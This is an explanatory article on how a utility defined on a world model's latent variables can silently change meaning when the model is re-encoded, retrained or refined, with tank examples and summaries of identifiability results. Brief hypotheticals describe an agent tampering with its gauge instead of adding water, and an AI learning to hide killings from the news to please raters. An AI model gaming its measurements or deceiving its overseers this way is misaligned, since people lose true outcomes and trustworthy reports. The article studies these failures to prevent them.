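# Keeping a utility function intact when the world model it is defined on changes

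## World models, latents and utilities defined on them

A world model is a learned model that turns an agent's observations into an internal state and predicts how that state changes under each action. Robots and game-playing programs use world models to predict the results of actions before taking them. To choose among the predicted futures, the agent needs a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. Many current designs compute that number from the world model's internal state instead of from the camera image or sensor reading.

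The internal state is learned in training, so it can change when developers train the model further on new data or replace it with one that describes the world in finer terms. The utility function's inputs then no longer mean what they meant when somebody wrote or trained it, and it can rank outcomes differently although nobody changed the goal. Peter de Blanc named the severe form of this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He imagines an agent that uses a classical physics model and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, the goal loses its inputs.

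### A simple agent

For example, an agent might have to keep 60 litres of water in a tank that loses a tenth of its contents every hour. Its only sensor is a float gauge, which reads too high whenever something props up the float. The reading is therefore the water level plus an error. The water level and the error are both latents, which are internal variables of the world model that the agent infers from observations but never observes directly.

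The world model's encoder computes latents from observations. Here it can work out both the water level and the gauge error from two readings an hour apart, if the agent leaves the tank alone in between, because the level falls as water drains while the error stays the same. The transition model predicts the latents an hour ahead for each action. It multiplies the level by 0.9, adds any inflow, and leaves the error unchanged unless the action touches the float. The decoder predicts the reading from the latents, here by adding them. Training adjusts all three parts together until the predicted readings match the real ones. The model's ontology is the set of states it uses to describe the world, here every pair of a level and an error.

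The utility head is a function that takes the latents as input and returns how good the represented outcome is. For the tank, it could be U(z) = −(level − 60)², where z is the pair of latents. The score is zero at 60 litres and falls on either side.

To plan, the agent encodes its readings so far and considers many sequences of actions a₁, …, a_H, where H is the number of hours it looks ahead. It runs each sequence through the transition model, which yields predicted latents z₁, …, z_H (or a probability distribution over them), and picks the sequence with the highest expected total

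E[U(z₁) + … + U(z_H)].

The agent usually carries out only the first action or first few, then takes a new reading and plans again. The decoder ties the latents to observations during training but plays no part in planning, which doesn't require predicting readings. Training only compares predicted readings with actual ones, so any latents that yield the right readings satisfy it, even if U was defined on different latents.

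### Why put the utility on latents?

Scoring the readings themselves would be simpler. Suppose the tank holds 40 litres and the gauge is accurate. The agent can open a valve, which adds 24 litres over the hour, or prop up the float, which raises the gauge reading by 24 litres.

| Action | Level after one hour | Gauge error | Reading | Utility of the reading | Utility of the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
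| Open the valve | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Prop up the float | 36 | 24 | 60 | 0 | −576 |

An agent whose utility function is defined on the reading is indifferent between opening the valve and propping up the float, and it will prop up the float if water costs anything. It would open the valve if its utility function were defined on the water level instead.

De Blanc's general argument is that people build agents because they want certain changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He would rather write the goal into the utility function than leave it in an external signal that the agent may try to manipulate. He grants that scoring percepts has one advantage, which is that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever model the agent adopts. An agent like AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design that maximizes the values arriving in a reward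 channel, therefore never faces an ontological crisis. Utility functions defined on latents, including Bill Hibbard's model-based utility functions, lack that immunity.

Defining utility on latents protects the goal only against the kinds of tampering that the world model can represent. If the tank agent's model had no variable for gauge error, its "level" would be the same as the gauge reading, and propping up the float would score as well as ever.

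John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that human values are defined on latent variables. Wentworth, an alignment researcher, models a person as an agent with a causal model of the world in which most variables are unobservable. People infer trees, cars and other people from light and sound, and these inferred things are what they care about. Someone can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet, or care whether a smile is genuine, even though sense data may not settle whether the strangers are happy or the smile is genuine. If nothing a person does affects a stranger, the person's behaviour also does not show how much they care about that stranger.

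Wentworth also insists that people value the actual state of these things, not their own estimate of it. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures show mass graves but doesn't notice killings that the pictures leave out, so the AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news.

The variables a person values belong to that person's world model and may not correspond to anything in the world. Someone can value the happiness of ghosts, for example. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latents in an agent's own model, and to say what "correspond" means. Without a solution, an AI that serves a person must either adopt the person's world model and perhaps predict badly, or use a better model in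 which the inputs to the person's values may not exist.

An agent whose own world model changes faces a milder version of this problem. Wentworth assumes that nobody can inspect the person's model directly, whereas developers can save an agent's old world model, run it on any observation and compare its latents with the new ones. But they cannot tell from the saved model whether an old latent ever stood for anything real, so an agent that has learned to value ghosts still has the same problem as a person who values them.

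### Where such utilities are in use

A programmer can write U by hand, as for the tank, only if they understand the ontology it is defined on. De Blanc points out that a programmer may not understand a learned ontology, and a modern encoder typically returns hundreds of unlabelled numbers. So developers either train the utility head from examples or replace it with a distance to a goal.

The Dreamer agents take the first route. Dreamer 3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), has all the parts of the tank agent, including a decoder that reconstructs the input and a reward predictor that reads the model's internal state. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, in which a small reward head learns from rewards recorded in a dataset. The agent then practises inside the world model, where the reward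 head scores its imagined attempts. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Dreamer's reward head still learns to predict a reward signal, so de Blanc's complaint about proxies applies to its training labels. But during imagined practice no outside reward corrects the head, so it acts as a utility on latents in the full sense. The project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that the head also detects success in imagined scenes. This is the developers' own assessment, and the whole practice phase depends on it being correct.

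Other planners use no rewards. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot-control model in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), adds an action-conditioned predictor to a frozen video encoder. The predictor is trained on about 62 hours of robot-arm video without reward labels. An operator supplies a picture of the goal, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted latents have the smallest sum of absolute differences from the encoding of that picture. In reaching tests, it brought the arm to within 4 cm of the target. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen V-JEPA encoder and the goal pictures and scales up the predictor.

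*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach on a much smaller scale, training a 15-million-parameter model, encoder and predictor together, on pixels and actions. The model's utility amounts to U(z) = −‖z − z_g‖², the negative squared distance between the last predicted latent z and the encoded goal image z_g. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) already builds a robot planner on this model.

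LeWorldModel is trained without a decoder. Maes and colleagues later trained one to see what the latents contained, and the decoded predictions kept the overall scene but lost some finer details, such as the angle of the robot's gripper. A utility function defined on those predicted latents cannot reliably rank outcomes by that angle.

Distance in latent space can also be a poor measure of success before the model changes. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares three ways of training such models, including LeWorldModel's, on a task with a cup that can tip over. All three confused tipped cups with upright ones, and planning failed in 38–52% of trials when the goal was forty steps away. Nothing in the training had given the distances a meaning. The utility of an agent like this already differs from its intended values, the ranking of real outcomes that the designer, or the agent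 before a change, meant the utility to express. Transferring the utility faithfully to a new model would preserve that difference.

Some alignment proposals would also define human values on a world model's latent states. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) suggests using an AI's world model to infer a person's utility function over sequences of latent states, then searching for actions that score well on it. One risk the paper lists is that the model's ontology could differ greatly from a human one and so bias the inferred utility towards something odd.

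### Three ways the model can change

The mildest change is re-encoding, or reparameterization, which changes the latent coordinates but leaves every prediction about observations the same. For example, if a Fahrenheit thermometer replaces a Celsius one in the same room, a rule that turns on the heating below 18 now leaves it off at 50°F (10°C). In the tank, a second training run might store the same two latents in the opposite order and predict identical readings. A utility head that still uses the first number as the level would now be using the gauge error. It would score the open valve at −3,600 and the propped-up float at −1,296, so the agent would choose the float. Training can sometimes limit which re-encodings are possible. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that, for one class of worlds, only a rotation or reflection remains possible.

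When a world model is retrained on new data, its encoder gradually comes to assign different latents to the same observation, which is known as representation drift. Similarly, a teacher who gave an essay 14 out of 20 ten years ago might give it 12 today, after reading several thousand more. The pupil who wrote it would then miss a scholarship cut-off of 13 that they would once have met. Unlike in the Fahrenheit case, there may be no exact conversion from old marks to new ones, because the teacher's judgement has changed along with the scale. A retrained world model likewise makes different, ideally better, predictions.

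The third change, ontology refinement, replaces the ontology with one that splits, merges, adds or drops states. For example, blood tests once reported a single cholesterol figure, and doctors told patients to lower it. Later tests reported LDL and HDL separately, and LDL is the one that clogs arteries. The old instruction does not settle whether to take a drug that lowers both. De Blanc's procedure for such cases looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's states, so that the agent can keep using its old utility function.

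One update can involve all three changes at once. A larger model trained on more data will have new coordinates, shifted latents and some distinctions its predecessor lacked. In every case, the developer needs to find a utility on the new latents that ranks real outcomes as the old utility did.

"Ranks" has to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes, because the agent maximizes an expected value. Suppose a new utility head for the tank returned −|level − 60| instead of −(level − 60)². Both functions rank definite levels in the same order. But given a choice between a certain 49 litres and an even chance of 40 or 60, an agent using the squared function takes the 49 litres (−121 against −200), while an agent using the new one takes the gamble (−10 against −11). To preserve every such choice, the new utility must equal the old one up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.

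Refinement adds a difficulty that no such formula removes. Suppose the new model shows that the tank has two chambers, and the old "level" was the total across both. The old model then represented thirty litres in each chamber and sixty in one as the same state, with a single utility. A new utility head could assign higher utility to either arrangement, or the same utility to both, and still agree with the old head's ranking of the old states.

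## Re-encoding the latents without changing any prediction

Every world model has many possible re-encodings. To see why, take a model with encoder e, transition model T and decoder d. Take also any invertible function f on its latents, meaning a function that some other function, f⁻¹, undoes exactly. A second model can then use

- the encoder e′(x) = f(e(x)), where x stands for the observations so far
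- the transition model T′(z′, a) = f(T(f⁻¹(z′), a))
- the decoder d′(z′) = d(f⁻¹(z′)).

The second model's latent state is f(z) wherever the first model's is z. For each action a, T′ applies f⁻¹ to recover z, applies the old transition, and then applies f to the result. The new decoder applies f⁻¹ before it produces a reading. Every f cancels with an f⁻¹, however long the sequence of actions, so both models predict the same observations. If the transitions are random, this is true for each possible result, so the predicted probabilities are also the same.

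The utilities do not agree. If developers attach the old utility head to the second model, the head receives f(z) where it used to receive z, so it scores the old state z as U(f(z)). To keep the old scores, they need

U′(z′) = U(f⁻¹(z′)),

because then U′(f(z)) = U(z). With U′, every sequence of actions has the same expected total as before and the agent makes the same plans. The unchanged head is safe only if U(f(z)) happens to equal cU(z) + k for some positive c and some constant k.

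Suppose a second training run in the tank example stores the pair (level + error, error) instead of (level, error). This re-encoding is invertible, since subtracting the second number from the first gives back the level. While nobody touches the float, the new transition model multiplies the first number by 0.9, then adds a tenth of the second number and any inflow. The decoder returns the first number. The predicted readings are all unchanged, but a utility head that treats the first number as the level now scores the gauge reading. Opening the valve and propping up the float both bring that number to 60, so both score 0, and the agent is indifferent between them again. The developers might not notice, because the level and the reading are equal whenever the gauge is accurate, and the old and new heads then give the same scores.

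### A quarter turn that reverses a ranking

Some current training methods determine the latents only up to a rotation. Let the latents be two numbers, and let U return the first. Outcome A has latents (1, 0) and outcome B has latents (0, −0.9), so A scores 1, B scores 0, and the agent prefers A. Now suppose a second training run produces a model that makes the same predictions but has its latents rotated 90° anticlockwise, which sends (x, y) to (−y, x). A moves to (0, 1) and B to (0.9, 0). If U is left unchanged, it gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 0.9, so the agent pursues B.

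The inverse rotation sends (x′, y′) to (y′, −x′), so the correct utility U(f⁻¹(z′)) returns y′ and restores the scores of 1 and 0. Developers can write this utility only if they know the rotation. Otherwise they have to estimate the rotation from observations that both models encode.

Suppose instead that the agent minimizes the Euclidean (straight-line) distance to a goal at (1, 0), where A lies. The result depends on how the developers saved the goal. If they saved the vector (1, 0), the new latents of A are 1.41 away from it and those of B only 0.1 away. If they saved a picture of the goal and run it through the new encoder, the goal moves to (0, 1) along with A, and both distances stay the same.

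| | A | B | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old latents | (1, 0) | (0, −0.9) | |
| New latents | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0) | |
| Old U, old latents | 1 | 0 | A |
| Old U, new latents | 0 | 0.9 | B |
| Corrected U′, new latents | 1 | 0 | A |
| Distance to goal, old latents | 0 | 1.35 | A |
| Distance to stored goal vector, new latents | 1.41 | 0.10 | B |
| Distance to re-encoded goal, new latents | 0 | 1.35 | A |

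Re-encoding the goal works here because a rotation Q preserves the distance between a latent z and the goal vector g: ‖Qz − Qg‖ = ‖z − g‖. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) describes how LeWorldModel's planner already handles goals this way, using one encoder for both the current frame and the goal picture. Developers who retrain such a model should therefore keep the goal picture and discard the old goal vector.

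### Which distances survive

Keeping the goal picture and running it through the new encoder preserves which outcomes are closer to the goal if the re-encoding rotates, reflects, shifts or uniformly scales the latents, but not always if it stretches some directions more than others. Suppose one outcome lies 2 units to the right of the goal and another lies 1 unit above it, so the second is closer. A re-encoding that triples all vertical distances puts the second outcome 3 units away, which makes the first closer.

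The choice of distance also matters. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and most rotations change it. Suppose outcome C's latents differ from the goal's by (1, 0) and outcome D's by (0.6, 0.6). Their L1 distances are 1 and 1.2, so C is closer. A turn of 45° changes the two differences to (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.85), with L1 distances of 1.41 and 0.85, so D is now closer. The Euclidean distances are 1 and 0.85 both before and after. (A quarter turn would have hidden the problem, because it only swaps coordinates and changes signs, which leaves L1 distances alone.)

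*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) contrasts LeWorldModel with V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans with the L1 distance. With n latents, a rotation can change an L1 distance by a factor of up to √n. V-JEPA 2-AC encodes a frame as 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000, so the factor is about 600 in the worst case. Its encoder stays frozen, so the latents cannot rotate while the predictor trains. The risk arises if somebody swaps in a newly trained encoder and assumes that keeping the same goal picture is enough to preserve the goal.

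Some indirect evidence suggests that a planner would lose little by switching to a distance that rotations preserve. *World Modeling through Spectral Alignment* (2026) compares Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two latent vectors, in LeWorldModel and in its own model, and finds that the choice has little effect on planning. Rotations preserve both measures, so a developer can choose either and still be protected against rotations of the latents. The comparison leaves out L1, however, so it doesn't settle what V-JEPA 2-AC would gain or lose by switching.

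A distance that survives re-encoding can still be a bad utility, as with the tipped cups. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* finds that, on a simple task in LeWorldModel, the Euclidean distance between latents grows with the physical distance to the goal only near the goal, and levels off further out. A planner far from the goal then gets little guidance, or is drawn to the wrong place. The paper hypothesizes that the latents lie near a curved surface, and proposes measuring distance along that surface. Rotating the whole surface doesn't change distances along it, so this distance would also survive a rotation if the new encoder processes the goal picture.

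### How much freedom training leaves

If every invertible f were possible after every training run, no fixed utility head would be safe. How far training narrows the possibilities depends on the latents' identifiability, which means that training determines them uniquely up to a stated family of transformations.

Without further assumptions, a very large family of re-encodings leaves every prediction unchanged. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) both showed that when an unknown nonlinear process turns latents into observations, the observations alone generally do not determine the latents. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers for this.

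*SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two latents that adds the square of the second to the first. The decoder subtracts the square, so the observations stay the same. The states (2, 1) and (2, 2) become (3, 1) and (6, 2). A utility head that returns the first latent used to score the two states equally, but now scores the second twice as high as the first. No rotation of the latents would restore the original scores.

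Restricting the distribution of the latents does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the latents follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which looks the same in every direction from the origin. A re-encoding can rotate each point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from it, winding straight lines into spirals. The re-encoded latents still follow a standard Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues use this spiral as a test case and conclude that a training method must also use how latents change over time.

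### Recovery up to a rotation

Klindt and colleagues study LeJEPA, a method for training an encoder without a decoder. Like other joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), it learns by predicting latents instead of images. One part of its training loss, the alignment part, penalizes distance between the latents of related observations, such as successive video frames. The other part pushes the overall distribution of latents towards a standard Gaussian, which stops the encoder from giving every observation the same latents. Many re-encodings that leave predicted observations unchanged would raise this loss by increasing the distances between the latents of related observations.

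Their first theorem concerns a world with N independent Gaussian latents that all fade towards their average at the same rate. Writing z for the true latents now and z′ for those a moment later,

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between one moment and the next. Let h(z) be the learned latents. If they follow a standard Gaussian exactly, the alignment loss cannot fall below 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches that minimum only if h(z) = Qz for some rotation or reflection Q.

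The proof splits each learned latent into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. From one moment to the next, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³, which are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 when ρ = 0.9. A learned latent with 80% of its variance in the linear part and 20% in the quadratic part therefore has a correlation of 0.882 and contributes 0.236 to the loss, whereas a purely linear one contributes 0.2. Any curvature raises the loss, so the strongly curved spiral has a higher loss than a linear encoding.

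Two perfect training runs on such a world produce latents Q₁z and Q₂z. The re-encoding from the first to the second is Q₂Q₁ᵀ, which is also a rotation or reflection and so preserves Euclidean distances. The distance to a goal therefore stays the same when the goal is re-encoded too, but an old utility head can still give wrong values on the new latents, as it did with A and B.

The recovery also works in simulations with thousands of latents. Klindt and colleagues scrambled Gaussian latents with a nonlinear network, then tested whether a linear map could recover them from the learned latents. The map explained over 99.9% of the variance with up to 2,048 latents. With 4,096, it explained only 66% at first, but over 99.9% after they raised the number of samples per training step from 256 to 1,024.

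LeJEPA has no predictor, but world models such as LeWorldModel do. In an experiment with eight latents, adding a small neural network as the predictor barely changed recovery (from 98.9% to 98.8% of variance). Klindt and colleagues have no proof for the case with a learned predictor. They warn that a flexible enough predictor could in principle compensate for a curved re-encoding without increasing the loss, and report only that training did not produce such solutions. Zhang and colleagues prove that only a rotation or reflection remains possible with a flexible predictor if the latents are Gaussian, their dynamics are linear and two further conditions hold.

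### Outside Gaussian worlds

The second theorem proves the converse. Within the class of worlds that Klindt and colleagues consider, where latents are independent, keep the same distribution over time and receive additive noise, only Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. For other distributions, the most persistent function of a latent over time still always rises, or always falls, as the latent increases, but it stretches some parts of the range more than others.

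Suppose such a re-encoding maps the values 0, 5 and 10 of a latent to 0, 7 and 10, and that the utility is the latent itself. Definite outcomes keep their order. But an agent that was indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 now scores the certain outcome at 7 and the gamble at 5, so it has become risk-averse as an unintended effect of the re-encoding.

Klindt and colleagues measured the effect on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained encoders on images of the arm, with joint angles either drawn from a Gaussian or recorded while a trained controller moved the arm towards targets. With Gaussian angles, a linear map explained up to 95% of the variance in the learned latents. With recorded angles, it never explained more than 50%. When the recorded images were one frame apart, a linear map from the latents recovered 71% of the variance in the shoulder angle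 and essentially none of the variance in the wrist angle, so a linear utility head on those latents could not have rewarded a particular wrist angle.

This matters because most recordings of agents are of agents pursuing a goal. The recorded arm movements violated several assumptions at once, including Gaussian latents and equal rates of fading, so the experiment doesn't show which violation was responsible. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data with movements closer to a random walk. They also argue that important latents often sum up many small influences and so tend towards a Gaussian, but they call this an argument rather than evidence.

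### When training stops short of the minimum

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, and the third theorem limits how much this can matter. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the best value for a linear encoder, and let ε measure how far the covariance of the learned latents is from that of a standard Gaussian. Then for some rotation or reflection Q,

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

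With ρ = 0.9, the denominator is 0.18. For two latents, the smallest possible loss is 0.4. If training ends at 0.418, then δ = 0.018 and D = 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 + 0.15² = 0.1225, so the typical distance between the learned latents and a perfect rotation of the true latents is at most 0.35, in units where each true latent has a standard deviation of 1. If two runs both meet this bound, a rotation maps one run's latents to the other's with a typical error of at most 0.70.

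The guarantee is weaker when the world changes more slowly. At ρ = 0.99, the same δ and ε give a bound of about 1.83, which is so close to the total variance of 2 that it guarantees almost nothing. An encoder can still be good when the bound is loose. In the Gaussian Reacher experiments, the encoders recovered the joint angles best at ρ = 0.99.

The bound also covers only the average error over states that occur in training. An average error of 0.35 does not rule out rare states where the latents are far from any rotation of the true ones. Planners search for the highest score, and a utility head may give its highest scores to those states.

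### Costs that carry over without correction

The fourth theorem applies these results to planning, where the planner minimizes a cost (a utility with the sign reversed). Suppose the encoder recovers the latents up to a rotation or reflection, h(z) = Qz, and no rotation or reflection of the latents changes the costs. Then planning with the learned latents gives the same plan, at the same expected cost, as planning with the true ones. The distance from the state to a goal meets the condition on costs if both are rotated or reflected together.

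The paper's appendix also lists linear functions wᵀz among the safe costs, provided that an engineer chooses the weights w in the learned coordinates. This is misleading for anyone who wants to reuse a utility. Rotating z changes wᵀz unless w is zero, so linear functions do not meet the theorem's condition. A planner with fixed weights w on the learned latents instead plans correctly for the weights Qᵀw on the true latents. In the example with A and B, keeping w = (1, 0) after the quarter turn amounts to using (0, −1) on the old latents, so the agent plans to minimize the second latent instead of maximizing the first.

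In the same appendix, Klindt and colleagues correctly require the encoder, transition model and cost to be consistent in the same learned coordinates. They work through the case of linear dynamics with a quadratic cost zᵀWz, a standard problem in control theory. If the latents are rotated by a matrix Q, a planner that replaces W with QWQᵀ and rotates the dynamics to match chooses exactly the same actions as before. A developer who updates the encoder and transition model but keeps W leaves the cost in the old coordinates.

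They tested the link between recovery and planning on Reacher with 30 pairs of start and goal images. For each pair, they drew a straight line between the two latent vectors, took 16 evenly spaced points on it, and found the nearest match to each point among 10,000 images with known joint angles. They then divided the length of the resulting joint-angle path by the straight-line distance, so a perfect path scores 1. Paths from the Gaussian encoder, whose latents were 95% linear in the joint angles, were statistically indistinguishable from perfect ones. Paths from the encoder trained on recorded movements, whose latents were 50% linear, were longer. Across all the encoders, path length fell as linear recovery improved.

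The experiment supports the claim that a nearly linear encoder keeps straight lines straight. But nobody searched over actions, and each goal went through the same encoder as its start, so the experiment doesn't test whether a utility function stays intact when the encoder changes.

### Actions that the recordings rarely contain

Klindt and colleagues' theorems cover the encoder. An agent also needs to know how its actions change the latents, and Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to these dynamics. In the worlds they study, the next state is Az + Ba plus noise, where z is the current state, A describes how the state changes without any action, and B describes the effect of the action a. They prove that training recovers the latents, A and B, all up to the same rotation or reflection, if two conditions hold.

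The first condition replaces the equal rates of fading. Suppose the current state and action in a tank predict 98% of the variance in the next gauge error but only 80% of the variance in the next level. A nonlinear function of the gauge error, such as its square, could then be up to 96% predictable (0.98²), which is more than the level. The theorem therefore no longer rules out an encoder that stores two functions of the gauge error and nothing about the level. With 90% and 85% instead, nonlinear functions of the gauge error could reach at most 81%, so the theorem would rule out such an encoder. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the errors changed smoothly across the condition's boundary.

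The second condition is that the recorded actions vary even when the state is the same. Suppose an operator always replaces exactly the tenth of the water that drains each hour. The level never changes in the recordings, so a model in which the tank has no leak and the valve adds no water fits them perfectly. An agent with that model and a correct utility head would predict that a full tank stays at 60 litres with the valve shut, for a score of 0. After an hour the real tank would hold 54 litres and score −36. Correcting the utility for a change of coordinates would not help, because no re-encoding links two models that predict different levels when the valve stays shut.

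A little variation in the actions is enough in principle but may not be in practice. For actions that vary around what the state dictates with variance σ², Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose excess error is δ in training and whose error on freely varied actions is δ/σ², which is a hundred times larger when σ = 0.1. The construction doesn't show that training will produce such a model, but in their simulations, models trained with little variation were accurate on the usual actions and poor on others. When a planner used the models to reach goals, its errors fell sharply as the variation increased and almost disappeared at the highest levels.

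### Narrowing the rotation to order and sign

Training with extra information can determine the latents more precisely than up to a rotation. Hua and colleagues use pairs of observations that share whatever matters for the task but differ in other ways, such as the same robot scene under two kinds of lighting. Their method, SplitJEPA, trains one block of latents to match within each pair. They prove that, in a Gaussian world, this block contains only the shared factors and the remaining latents contain only the varying ones, each up to a rotation or reflection within its own block.

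A utility head that takes only the shared block as input cannot start to reward lighting after retraining, although it may still confuse one shared factor with another. This guarantee holds only if the training pairs vary in every irrelevant direction. If camera angle and lighting always change together in a fixed proportion, some other combination of the two never changes, and training cannot distinguish that combination from a factor that matters.

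*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separates the individual latents. In one example, a household robot has to slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If one learned latent mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also move the knife. No statistic of a Gaussian distribution reveals this mixing, because every rotation leaves the distribution unchanged.

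Zheng and colleagues look instead at which parts of the observation each latent affects. If position changes one set of pixels and colour changes another, then a latent that mixes the two changes both sets. DSReg searches for the rotation that gives the latents the fewest such effects in total, and it can do this on an encoder that is already trained. They prove that the search finds the true latents, up to their order and signs, if no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables and the effects do not happen to cancel.

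The tank fails the first condition because the water level and the gauge error both affect every reading. A camera pointed at the water would fix this, since only the level would affect the picture.

Where DSReg's conditions hold, only the order and signs of the latents can still change, which allows eight combinations for two latents. For a utility head that returns the first latent, two of the eight leave the scores unchanged, four make it score the other latent, and two reverse the sign of the scores. A reversed sign is worse than most rotations, which reorder only some outcomes, because it reverses the whole ranking and makes the agent minimize what it used to maximize. A controller built to keep a reservoir as full as possible would drain it, even though its model still predicted the water correctly. The error is also easy to find, because two observations, one with the reservoir visibly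 fuller than the other, are enough to show whether the latent rises or falls as the reservoir fills.

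## Retraining: frozen, co-trained and re-fitted utilities

The exact correction for a re-encoding works only if the old and new models make the same predictions, and retraining on new data usually changes those predictions. The new model may also separate two states that the old model encoded identically, in which case the new latents are not a function of the old ones. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists representation drift as an open problem for latent world models because drift undermines the consistency of imagined data.

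Drift affects the utility differently depending on how developers treat the head. They can freeze it, keep training it with the rest of the model, or store the goal outside the latents and fit a new head after every update.

### A frozen head on moving latents

Suppose retraining shifts the latents of some outcome from z to z + Δ, although the outcome itself is the same. The score from a frozen head then changes by

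U(z + Δ) − U(z) ≈ ∇U(z) · Δ,

where the gradient ∇U(z) lists how fast the score rises with each latent. Drift in a direction that doesn't affect the score does no harm. In the tank, where U = −(level − 60)², the gradient with respect to the level is 20 at 50 litres. If retraining adds 1 to every encoded level, a tank with 50 litres scores −81 instead of −100, a rise of 19 where the approximation gives 20. A tank with 59 litres now gets the top score, so the agent keeps the tank one litre too low.

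The same shift would not change a linear head's ranking, because it would add the same constant to every score. The ranking changes only if different outcomes drift differently, as they do in a rotation. Suppose a linear head wᵀz scores standard Gaussian latents, and retraining rotates the latents by an angle θ in a plane that contains w. The frozen head then scores outcomes as if the latents had stayed the same and its weights had turned by θ. The correlation between two linear scores of these latents is the cosine of the angle between their weights, so the head's scores before and after retraining have correlation cos θ.

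The angle θ between the old and new weights also gives the share of outcome pairs whose ranking reverses. The difference between two random outcomes points in a random direction, so the old and new weights rank the pair differently with probability θ/180°.

| Rotation | Correlation of old and new scores | Pairs that swap places |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 6% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 17% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 33% |
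| 90° | 0 | 50% |
| 180° | −1 | 100% |

If the agent picks outcomes with high new scores, their old scores are on average cos θ times as high (measuring both from the mean). A 10° turn therefore loses about 1.5% of the utility the agent expects, and a 60° turn loses half. Beyond 90°, the agent picks outcomes that the old head scored below the mean on average. A rotation in a plane at right angles to w changes no scores.

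*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) bounds how much drift can change a score, even when the drift is large. If moving the latents by a distance d changes the score by at most L × d, two outcomes keep their order whenever their old scores differ by more than 2L times the largest drift. The paper's function adjusts rewards for training a language model. The bound supports computing the function's inputs with a frozen copy of that model, because the drift is then zero. The paper also cites earlier work in which the randomness of training made latents wander like a diffusing particle. Typical drift then grows with the square root of training time, so four times as much training doubles it.

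### Similar predictions with different latents

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that an update that barely changes a model's predictions can still change its latents substantially. They study models that turn an input x into a latent vector f(x), hold a vector g(y) for each possible label y, and give each label a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2, where the labels are the possible next tokens. If two such models make exactly the same predictions, and their vectors span all M latent dimensions, an invertible linear map converts one model's latents into the other's.

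Their Theorem 3.1 shows that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee that two models' latents are close to linearly related. The theorem measures the difference in predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal. If there are at least M + 1 labels, then for any ε > 0 there are two models with an average KL divergence below ε whose latents are far from any linear map of each other.

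The proof starts with a model whose label vectors all have length ρ, and in which each input's latents are closest in direction to the vector of its most likely label. To build the second model, Nielsen and colleagues shuffle the label vectors and move each cluster of inputs along with its label, so every input keeps its most likely label. The two models differ only in the probabilities of the unlikely labels, which depend on which clusters are neighbours. Increasing ρ shrinks these probabilities towards zero, and the KL divergence with them, but doesn't move the latents. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the two sets of latents, after the best linear matching, stayed at or below 0.001.

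A frozen head on the second model could therefore give one cluster the scores meant for another, and the change would barely show up in a test of predictions.

Nielsen and colleagues restore the guarantee with a stricter measure that compares log probabilities. A fall from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand then counts as much as a fall from certainty to one in a hundred. For each label y, the main part of the measure is

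√Var[ log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y) ],

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities, the variance is over inputs x, and ψ(y) is the standard deviation of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) for a fixed reference label y₀. They make a similar comparison across labels for a chosen set of inputs, and take the largest value found. (Two more terms, with a very small weight, make the measure a true distance.) Theorem 4.6 states that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the latents, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε. The theorem first multiplies each model's latents by that model's own label vectors, to put them in comparable coordinates, and it requires those vectors to span the latent space even without one of the labels.

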